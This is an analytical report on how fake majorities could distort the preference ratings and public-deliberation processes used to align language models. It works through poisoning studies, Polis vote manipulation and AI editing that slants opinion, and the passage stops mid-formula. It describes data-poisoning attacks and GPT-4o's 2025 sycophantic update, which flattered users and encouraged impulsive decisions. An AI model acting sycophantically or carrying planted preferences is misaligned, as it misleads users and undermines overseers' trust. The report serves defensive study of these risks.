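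Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but does not avoid this. As Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the method fits the language model to the same comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, and β again sets how strongly the model is pulled towards the reference policy.

Real training only approximates the ideal result. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cautions that how an error in the scores affects the final model may depend on the training algorithm, the penalty and the type of model. The formulas predict the direction of a change well, but its size only roughly.

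### Why more raters do not remove a common shift

A developer who asks *n* raters to compare two answers wants to know what share would prefer A if there were no fake majority. The expected error of the estimate has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true share. The bias is the error that every sample has in common, here the common shift. The variance measures how widely individual choices scatter, and *n* is the number of raters, assuming they answer independently. Adding raters reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias.

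Suppose a fake majority has lowered support for A from 55% to 53.5%. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for different sample sizes.

| Raters | Random error alone | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

With about 1,100 raters, the shift and the random error are equally large, and beyond that extra raters help very little.

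Developers seldom ask a thousand people about one pair of answers, though. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with an average of 3.1 raters per answer. With so few raters, the random error for one comparison is close to 30 points, far larger than a 1.5-point shift. The shift can still matter because a reward model learns from many related comparisons at once. Across a hundred questions about housing, random errors largely cancel, while a campaign for rent caps pushes the ratings in the same direction on every question.

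Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters who work under stress, perhaps after hours of reading disturbing material. They calculate the shift in the overall result as the share of ratings made under stress multiplied by the effect of stress on those ratings. They also note that raters who share working conditions are not fully independent. For illustration, if raters come in clusters of 200 and the correlation within each cluster is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Clustering doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Raters who follow the same news might cluster in a similar way, though nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

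Careless mistakes do much less damage than a shift that raters share. If raters press the wrong button on 10% of comparisons, support for A falls from 55% to 54%. If 10% of all the labels change from A to B, it falls to 45% and the majority reverses. This may be why training can work despite so many random mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that preference training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. Mistakes that depend on the content of a comparison are more like the changes a campaign would cause. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the performance of standard direct preference optimisation fell rapidly as the share of such mistakes grew, though methods built to tolerate wrong labels did better.

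### Three scenarios for a near-even question

A rating pool's susceptibility to a fake majority can be estimated by multiplying the share of raters exposed to it by its average effect on them. The scenarios below apply this estimate to a question on which 55% of raters would otherwise prefer A. The exposure and effect in every row are assumptions. The last column also assumes a β of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often.

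| Scenario | Raters exposed | Effect on them | Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake majority | 0% | None | 55% | 0.201 | 88% |
| Low | 5% | 2 points | 54.9% | 0.197 | 88% |
| Middle | 30% | 5 points | 53.5% | 0.140 | 80% |
| High | 60% | 10 points | 49% | −0.040 | 40% |

The low scenario resembles the Russian campaign of 2016, in which few people saw many of the posts. It has almost no effect on the model, and a developer would need around 250,000 independent raters for the shift to be as large as the random error.

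The effect in the middle scenario is close to the one Donati and Song measured after six opposing comments. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people rate answers according to their attitudes, a shift of 0.118 standard deviations would lower support for A from 55% to about 50% among those who read the comments. There is much less evidence for the assumption that 30% of raters are exposed. In Donati and Song's survey, 86% of American adults said they read social media comments at least sometimes, so a campaign has a large potential audience, but nobody knows how often those readers encounter a fake majority.

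The high scenario is a stress test. Its 10-point effect is about half of what the actors in Bern probably achieved by speaking aloud, but a campaign would have to reach most raters, and its influence would have to last until they rated answers. For an ordinary political question, an outcome near the low scenario seems most likely. The middle scenario is plausible if somebody runs a long campaign on the issue in places raters can hardly avoid, such as under the main news stories.

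In the high scenario, a 6-point change among raters becomes a 48-point change in the model because of the assumed β. With a β of 1, the model would go from giving A 55% of the time to 49%, and with a β of 0.05, from 98% to 31%. Companies do not publish enough about their training to show which β is closest to practice.

### Why large majorities are safer

The same three scenarios do very little to a question on which 80% of raters prefer A.

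| Scenario | Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake majority | 80% | 1.386 | Over 99.99% |
| Low | 79.9% | 1.380 | Over 99.99% |
| Middle | 78.5% | 1.295 | Over 99.99% |
| High | 74% | 1.046 | Over 99.99% |

A campaign would have to shift the whole pool by more than 30 points to reverse this majority. Even the high scenario probably overstates the danger, because when most people are firmly on one side, fewer are close enough to the dividing line to cross it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the shift that Donati and Song measured would shrink an 80% majority by about 3.5 points and a 55% majority by nearly 5.

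This stability comes partly from the small β. With a β of 1, the high scenario would lower the model's share of A from 80% to 74%, the same 6 points that the near-even question loses. The model would still favor A, though.

It is easy to find questions about AI behaviour on which raters are almost evenly split. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that PRISM's participants disagreed about how human-like a model should be, and that some asked for a friend and others for a machine. In Ali and colleagues' data, raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases, though this counts even a one-step difference on a five-point scale. A large majority of raters would oppose a campaign to make chatbots explain how to build a bomb, but a campaign to make chatbots sound more sympathetic to one side of a housing dispute might need to sway only a few raters in a hundred.

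### What makes the effect smaller

Rater guidelines are the most obvious of several things that could make the real effect smaller than in these scenarios. A rule that answers on political disputes must give each side's best arguments would favour Answer A in the rent-cap example, whatever the rater thinks of rent caps. Many preference tasks have less specific rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and then reduced their feedback to one score. PRISM's participants and people who press a thumbs-up button can apply any standard they like. Guidelines also leave room for judgment, so a rater who has come to believe that nearly everyone supports the cap may honestly find Answer B balanced. No known experiment tests whether guidelines protect ratings from a fake majority.

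The effect probably also fades with time, since a rater may have read the comments weeks before rating anything. If half of the effect has faded by then, the middle scenario leaves 54.25% of raters preferring A, and the model gives A 85% of the time instead of 80%. But a campaign that keeps posting could renew the effect before it fades. Campaigns may cancel each other out if opponents of a policy also run fake accounts, since only the net shift affects the reward model.

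Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with public controversy. No astroturfing campaigns are known to target everyday questions such as how to fix a spreadsheet, so exposure to synthetic opinion on them should be close to zero. It is less clear whether a shift on one subject would spread to others. When Ali and colleagues trained models on one group's ratings of toxicity, the models' emotional awareness did not change significantly, and training on ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity. That is encouraging, but the study tested spread between qualities of an answer, not between subjects. A reward model that has learned to favour confident support for rent caps might well favour confident support for a minimum wage too.

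Shapira and colleagues show that training on a biased reward changes a model little if it already strongly favored one kind of answer. If the reference policy gave A 90% of the time, the high scenario would lower A's share from 98.5% to 86%, and A would still be the usual answer.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that it isn't enough for raters to lean the wrong way on most comparisons. Under ideal conditions, the result depends on the average score gap between the two kinds of answer, so a strong preference on a few comparisons can outweigh a weak opposing one on many. One comparison with an 80% majority has a larger score gap than thirty comparisons at 49% combined. A campaign that tips many questions only slightly might therefore fail to change the model's general approach if raters have a few strong opinions on the other side.

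### What happens when raters sincerely disagree

Ali and colleagues ran the closest test of whether sincere differences among raters affect a trained model. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts related to gender. Conservatives tended to find the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men found them less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained versions of seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from different groups.

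Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and on Black participants' ratings differed by 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini scored the models, and its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time.

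Ordinary, honest differences among raters do affect a model's behaviour. The changes are far smaller than the 48-point swing in the high scenario, but the two are hard to compare because Ali and colleagues measured an average over many answers, while the scenarios track the choice between two. Their groups also differed in lasting ways that applied to every member, whereas a fake majority would reach only some raters and might influence them only briefly. A campaign with limited reach would probably produce a smaller average change than Ali and colleagues found.

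Shapira and colleagues studied a different bias, the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the difference in average scores predicted.

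They suggest that some of this bias may come from raters who share the user's mistaken belief and prefer answers that match it. They expect the problem to be worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, but they have not tested this. PRISM collected its ratings this way, and so do thumbs-up buttons. If they are right, a fake majority could influence such data both by changing what people ask and by changing which answers they prefer.

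### Experiments with altered preferences

Security researchers have deliberately changed preference data and measured the result. The shares of labels they changed are not very different from those in the scenarios, where a fake majority changes a net 0.1%, 1.5% or 6% of the labels on one question. But the researchers changed a share of the whole dataset, while a campaign would affect only the comparisons about its subject. If questions about housing made up 1% of the comparisons, the middle scenario would change 0.015% of all labels.

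*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study, covering 22 models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined manipulated user feedback, mostly on one small open model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a smaller test.

| Study | Share altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, unwanted mentions of a brand, politician or issue | 3% | Average rise of under 1 to 82 points, depending on the model |
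| Fu and colleagues, worse answers | 5% | Average fall in quality scores of 13 to 33 points |
| Hillel and colleagues, invented facts | 10% of 2,000 items | False choices on multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to 51–65% |
| Hillel and colleagues, false financial news | 100 items added to 10,000 clean ones | False choices at 73%, against 34% with no altered items |
| Hillel and colleagues, insecure code | 10% of 2,000 items | Insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers |
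| Hillel and colleagues, open-ended questions about facts | 50% of 10,000 items | False answers 16% of the time |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% | The learned preference carried over only partly to what the model wrote |

As the range in the first row shows, no single figure applies to every model. Larger models were not reliably safer, and the most affected model was among the largest in the study, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models also behaved almost normally except in situations the researchers had chosen, whereas a sincere shift in opinion is not limited to chosen situations.

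Fu and colleagues' figures suggest that the smallest amounts of altered data have a mild effect, although they conclude that even a very small amount can change a model dramatically. For one model and one brand, the fitted curve implies that each extra percentage point of altered data multiplied the rate of mentions by about four, so altering 0.1% of the data would raise the rate by only about 15%, from a starting rate well below one mention per thousand answers. If sincere shifts worked the same way, the low scenario would be as harmless as the formulas suggest.

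Hillel and colleagues found that the number of altered items mattered more than their share of the data. They think that clean feedback on other subjects does little to cancel a consistent push on one subject. A few thousand distorted ratings about housing could therefore still affect a model's answers on housing, even among millions of ratings about other things. The unrelated ratings may limit how far the distortion spreads to other subjects without reducing it on housing.

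Their results also depend heavily on how they tested the model. On multiple-choice questions it often picked the falsehood, but when it answered in its own words, it mostly kept to what it had learned earlier. The altered feedback worked better for insecure code, and the researchers suspect that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than assert a new fact. Choosing a one-sided framing of rent caps over a balanced one looks more like the code case, since any language model can already write both. The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, false answers appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this effect comparable to their main results, but it is clearly much weaker.

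All of these experiments used data altered to produce a particular behaviour. Raters influenced by a fake majority aimed at voters would still disagree with one another, so the same number of changed labels would probably have less effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best public example of user feedback helping to make a deployed model worse involved no known manipulation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the earlier version the next day.

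OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that it trains its models with many reward signals, each with its own weight, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable answers.

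For at least one model, then, a thumbs-up was a training signal and not just permission to use a chat. The episode also shows why giving a biased signal more weight increases the effect of the bias, even if the ratings haven't changed. If the score from human comparisons counts for half of the total reward and the other signals don't favor either answer, the high scenario lowers A's share from 73% to 45%, instead of from 88% to 40%.

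The evidence is limited because OpenAI gave an early assessment of several changes made at once, did not publish the weights, and did not say what would have happened without the thumbs data. The users were also real people reacting to the model's manner, not following a fake majority. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the company's openness but thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

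The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests before its release, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. That trial could not expose the sycophancy, since the people in it were likely to enjoy agreement as much as the people whose ratings had trained the model. A developer would have the same problem if it checked a model's answers on rent caps with new raters who had read the same fake comments as the old ones. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

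## Surveys and public deliberation used to write model rules

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, prefers written principles to "opaque choices by crowdworkers", partly because anyone can read a written rule and object to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public to help write such rules.

A fake majority would affect rules differently from ratings. A small shift among raters changes a reward model slightly, but a rule is either included in the document or left out. The same shift will usually leave the rules unchanged, but occasionally it will decide whether a rule is included. If the rule is included, training applies it to every answer it covers.

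### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, had members of the American public write principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe theirs was the first model trained on principles written this way.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They saw one statement at a time, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants submitted 1,127 statements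 and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers then made several judgment calls. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by how widely both groups agreed with it. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models. This put the cutoff at 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI model used these instructions to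 judge which answers were less harmful.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence for the landing, while Anthropic's refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

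Replacing about half of the ideas in a constitution therefore had a noticeable but modest effect on the model. One contaminated principle among many would probably change the model's average behaviour very little, though it could have a larger effect on the subject it covers.

### OpenAI's survey and later projects

For its 2025 collective alignment study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and wrote criteria of their own. They did not read the Model Spec.

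OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the AI rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content.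 The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The automated method favours whatever change increases agreement with the participants, so if a fake majority had moved their views in one direction, the best-scoring proposal would move the Spec the same way. The staff review offers some protection because reviewers also considered risks that the survey could not show, such as a permissive rule helping people run mass manipulation campaigns. But they would have no obvious reason to distrust the sincere explanations of people whom a campaign had influenced.

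OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. The Collective Intelligence Project has moved on to a larger international effort, which its *Global Dialogues* describes as a way to bring the public into decisions that now fall to a few people. According to the organization's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, the effort collects answers from thousands of people in over 70 countries and publishes the data for anyone to use. It is unclear whether any developer has changed a rule because of the results.

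A worldwide sample would dilute the effect of a campaign that reaches only one country. This helps less with a rule about a national dispute, because a developer would probably look only at that country's answers.

### Where a fake majority can enter

A fake majority could first have an effect when organisers choose the questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements, which made up about 18% of the final set in the median conversation. A campaign can't write these statements, but it can make an issue seem urgent or already settled to the organisers. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 statements had much effect on the result, because participants added so many more.

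Participants' statements can also repeat a campaign's message. Someone who has spent a month reading that every sensible person supports rent caps may propose that AI models should treat the caps as mainstream, or agree with someone else who does. Repetition does less damage here than in a comment section because Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and merged similar statements, so an idea that a hundred people submitted counted only once.

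Polis is designed to show a statement more often if it has drawn agreement, so early votes strongly influence which statements people see. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone opposed, if the two are otherwise alike. Gelauff adds that if the first few participants pass on a statement, others may rarely see it. A few fake participants who arrived early could thus keep real ones from judging an idea. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug removed this weakness by giving all statements the same chance of appearing.

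Polis can also show results to people who are still voting. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says in *Opinion Groups* that the aim is to let participants see where they stand and what people in other groups think. But it accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that this makes it harder to say whether the tool measures opinion or builds consensus. Organisers can turn the display off. When Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues described the software in *Polis* (2021), no study had measured how the display affects participants. If the display is on, the impersonation route leads into the influence route, because real participants can see the majority created by fake votes, much like the download counts in Salganik and colleagues' song experiment.

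How easily fake voters can take part depends on how participants are recruited. The standard version of Polis favours easy access over identification, and Gelauff points out that a person who clears their browser's cookies may count as several people. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations because of doubts about the votes, but did not set out to measure fraud. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes a design for online deliberation. Its experiments assume that every participant is authenticated, and it leaves the surrounding infrastructure to deal with fake identities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recruited samples would be harder to flood than an open page like the British vaping consultation.

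Finally, organisers moderate and interpret the public's answers. In the conversations Gelauff studied, they rejected about 45% of participants' statements. Moderation lets organisers remove a campaign's slogans, but they may also remove a genuine view that they have come to see as fringe. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that writing the opening statements and moderating the rest can silence people or bias the results. They see great promise in using AI to summarise what participants said, if people check its work.

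### How an invented minority can gain a veto

Huang and colleagues didn't choose statements by simple majority. They used a Polis score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the calculation, which in symbols is:

score = product over all groups of (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

*A* is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement, and *N* is the number in that group who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 make a group's estimated agreement one half when no one in it has voted, and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate.

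Suppose that 80 of 100 people in one group and 60 of 100 in another agree with a statement. The statement's score is 81/102 × 61/102, or about 0.47. Then 50 fake participants join and all disagree. If the software places them in the second group, that group's agreement falls to 61/152 and the score falls to about 0.32. If it treats them as a third group, it multiplies the original score by 1/52, giving about 0.01.

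| Situation | Agreement among all voters | Lowest agreement in any group | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake participants | 70% | 60% | 0.47 |
| 50 fakes inside the second group | 56% | 40% | 0.32 |
| 50 fakes as a third group | 56% | 0% | 0.01 |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. Under simple majority rule, though, the statement would pass in all three situations. The Polis score gives every group equal weight regardless of size, so 50 people who form their own group can outweigh 200 others. Even ten fake participants in a separate group would cut the score to 0.04.

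The score works this way because the Computational Democracy Project wants a small group united in opposition to be able to stop a statement, so that large groups can't simply get their way. If the 50 objectors were real people with disabilities, and the statement would make a chatbot harder for them to use, a developer should want the score to fall sharply. The formula uses only votes, so it protects an invented minority as well as a real one. A minimum group size would take the veto away from both small blocs of fake participants and small real communities.

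The fakes might not form a group of their own. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to all their votes, tries dividing them into two to five groups, and picks the number that separates them most clearly. It generally ignores anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. Polis reported only two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations for which Gelauff had a count. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one and so depends on the order in which votes arrive. A detail like this could determine whether the statement in the example scores 0.32 or 0.01.

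The number of groups affects a statement's score even if every participant is real. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. To reach Huang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.723, a statement needed about 85% support in each of their two groups. With five groups, it would have needed about 94% in each.

Their cutoff was also close to the median score of 0.70, so many statements were probably near it. Each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes on average. Suppose that 81 of 90 voters in the larger group and 45 of 50 in the smaller one agreed with a statement, giving it a score of 0.79. Five fake votes against it in the smaller group would lower the score to just under 0.72, and another statement would take its place. The average participant voted on about one statement in eight, so producing those five votes would take roughly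 40 fake participants voting at the same rate. An operator would find it hard to place 40 accounts in a sample of 1,002, but much easier to place them in an open conversation. Statements that nearly everyone supported would have stayed above the cutoff, just as large majorities among raters withstand contamination.

Other ways of scoring statements are less exposed to this problem. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a platform that scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Remesh typically fixes the groups beforehand, for example as Israelis and Palestinians, so an operator can infiltrate a group but can't invent a new one. But organisers have to know in advance which divisions matter.

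Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, divide participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, measure support for the scored statement on both sides, and average the results. In their experiments, these scores held up much better than Polis's when votes were missing. They did not test fake accounts. A bloc of fakes would probably lose most of its veto, and so would a small real minority, because in most of the divisions either group would share a side with many real people outside it.

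Fake accounts could also create agreement instead of blocking it. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) warns that a coordinated group could make a note in a crowdsourced fact-checking system appear to have support from people with opposing views. Requiring support from several groups therefore does not guarantee that the support is real.

### Whether deliberation weakens imported beliefs

Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects did not discuss the questions with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views. It might also weaken beliefs that people had picked up from a fake majority.

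Whether it does may depend on what the campaign changed. Suppose the renter in the rent-cap example thinks nine in ten residents support the cap. If the comments changed only her belief about other people, a discussion with ten randomly chosen residents could correct it, because she would find that about half of them oppose the cap. But if the comments also won over some of those residents, she would meet more supporters. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although they had all read the same fake comments.

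Deliberative polling is the best-known method for studying how discussion changes opinion. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, let them talk in small moderated groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In the 2019 experiment America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues. Their policy views became less polarised than those of a control group. This is good evidence that deliberation can change opinions on contested subjects, but the experiment did not test people who had first been exposed to a fake majority.

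AI mediation offers a cheaper form of deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. People in groups of up to five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used those predictions to simulate an election. Participants then ranked the leading statements and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

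Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. They often changed their views, and groups were less divided afterwards. Sharing opinions with others did not have this effect on its own, which makes it less likely that people will drop an imported belief as soon as they learn what others really think. Lorenz and colleagues' experiment in Zurich showed that people can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

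The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also reports that participants in the experiment almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They never dealt with one another directly, which removes much of the reason to give an answer that pleases others. The researchers found no statistical link between slants in the system's statements and how people changed their minds. These results suggest that normative influence was weak.

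The system offers less protection against false information. Its designers deliberately chose to combine opinions fairly without judging what they were based on, so a false belief about public support for a policy could pass into the group's statement. The essay suggests adding balanced background material or an AI assistant that helps people check facts. A briefing on rent caps, for example, would need reliable evidence about how many people support them, as well as evidence about how they affect rents.

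Fake participants could have a large influence on an AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine, because one fake participant is a fifth of a five-person group. After processing participants' criticisms, the machine tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers justified, so an invented minority could benefit, as it can in Polis. The machine's predictions come from a reward model trained on people's preferences, so contaminated preference data might also bias the mediator itself.

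### Discussion as a form of influence

Critics can reply that discussion is itself social influence, so there is no reason to treat opinions after deliberation as purer than opinions before it. This objection has some force, since Mallinson and Hatemi found that discussion changed far more opinions than written information did. The Computational Democracy Project leaves open whether the social side of forming opinions is "normal and good".

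Deliberation also influences people, but in ways they can examine. The other speakers are real, each counts once, and participants can ask them for reasons. An operator with several hundred accounts hides the facts a reader would need to judge the apparent agreement. *Computation and Deliberation*, a BLOG@CACM response to Tessler et al., argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. On that view, keeping participants apart may reduce the pressure to conform, but it also removes some of what makes their influence on one another acceptable.

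This answer explains why influence from real people may be legitimate, but it doesn't show that a group's conclusions are free of conformity. A confident speaker can still sway the rest of the table, and someone may give in to end an argument. Collecting private answers before and after the discussion would help distinguish people who changed their minds from those who only went along.

Deliberation also creates a gap between participants' views and everyone else's. Voters who spent a weekend at America in One Room ended up with different views from those who stayed at home. Rules based on the participants' conclusions reflect what some people came to think under good conditions, which may differ from what most of a developer's users think. Using those conclusions can be a reasonable choice, but the developer should describe the rules as the result of a deliberation, not as current public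 opinion.

Comparing groups that never met can help separate the effect of one persuasive speaker from that of a widely convincing argument. When Tessler et al. repeated their study with a representative British sample, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. One loud participant could not have caused this, but good arguments might have, and so might something people in all the groups had read beforehand. A fake majority that had reached the whole country would produce the same pattern.

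## How trained models feed opinion back to the public

A model trained on shifted ratings or rules answers questions and edits text for millions of people, some of whom later rate answers or fill in surveys. In the rent-cap example, a model that has learned to favour Answer B presents the cap as the sensible mainstream position. A tenant who never saw the fake comments may get the same message from the chatbot, take it for a neutral summary, and repeat it in the next round of preference data.

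Researchers have measured two parts of this loop: how AI editing alters the opinions people express, and how a biased AI changes the judgment of people who use it. They rely on mathematical models and simulations to estimate the effect over many rounds.

### AI editing and the opinions people seem to hold

A chatbot can affect what people think others believe, even if they never use it, because its users post what it writes for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their views on three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced a second version from the writer's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people judged both versions without being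 told that AI was involved.

On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem more alike. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up, warning writers about the distortion did not change how often they edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them.

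Public opinion can look more extreme without appearing to shift toward either side. If supporters and opponents of a rent cap both sound surer than they are, readers will think the public is more divided than it is, but the apparent majority may stay the same.

The distortion was hard to remove. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Generating several drafts and using reward models to pick the most faithful one cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Further training on users' preferences might therefore undo the correction.

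Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether AI edits lean in one direction, which could shift collective opinion. They had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the author's meaning. Text classifiers then scored the original and edited versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted posts in one direction on at least some topics, such as towards gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly leaned the same way.

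Tone may explain part of the lean. When one of the models, Google's Gemma 3, improved posts from Twitter, it made them more favourable to Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and every other topic except atheism. Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes writers seem friendlier and more optimistic, and a classifier might label a cheerful post as supportive. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not ask human readers to score the edits, so it is uncertain how much of the lean a person would notice.

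A slanted chatbot is also weak evidence of contaminated preference data, because a slant can come from a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, X's published instructions and asked it to explain 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38). When the researchers removed a guideline about challenging "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer significant.

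### How a social network can enlarge a small lean

To estimate what such edits do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how people influence one another. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they see

λ is a person's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion. The average can give some acquaintances more weight than others. AI enters because people see an edited version of each opinion. In the simplest case, the AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where ν is the position that the AI leaves unchanged and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives the edit. The AI then acts like an extra neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

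These opinions settle at an equilibrium. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average ends up away from where it would have been without AI by:

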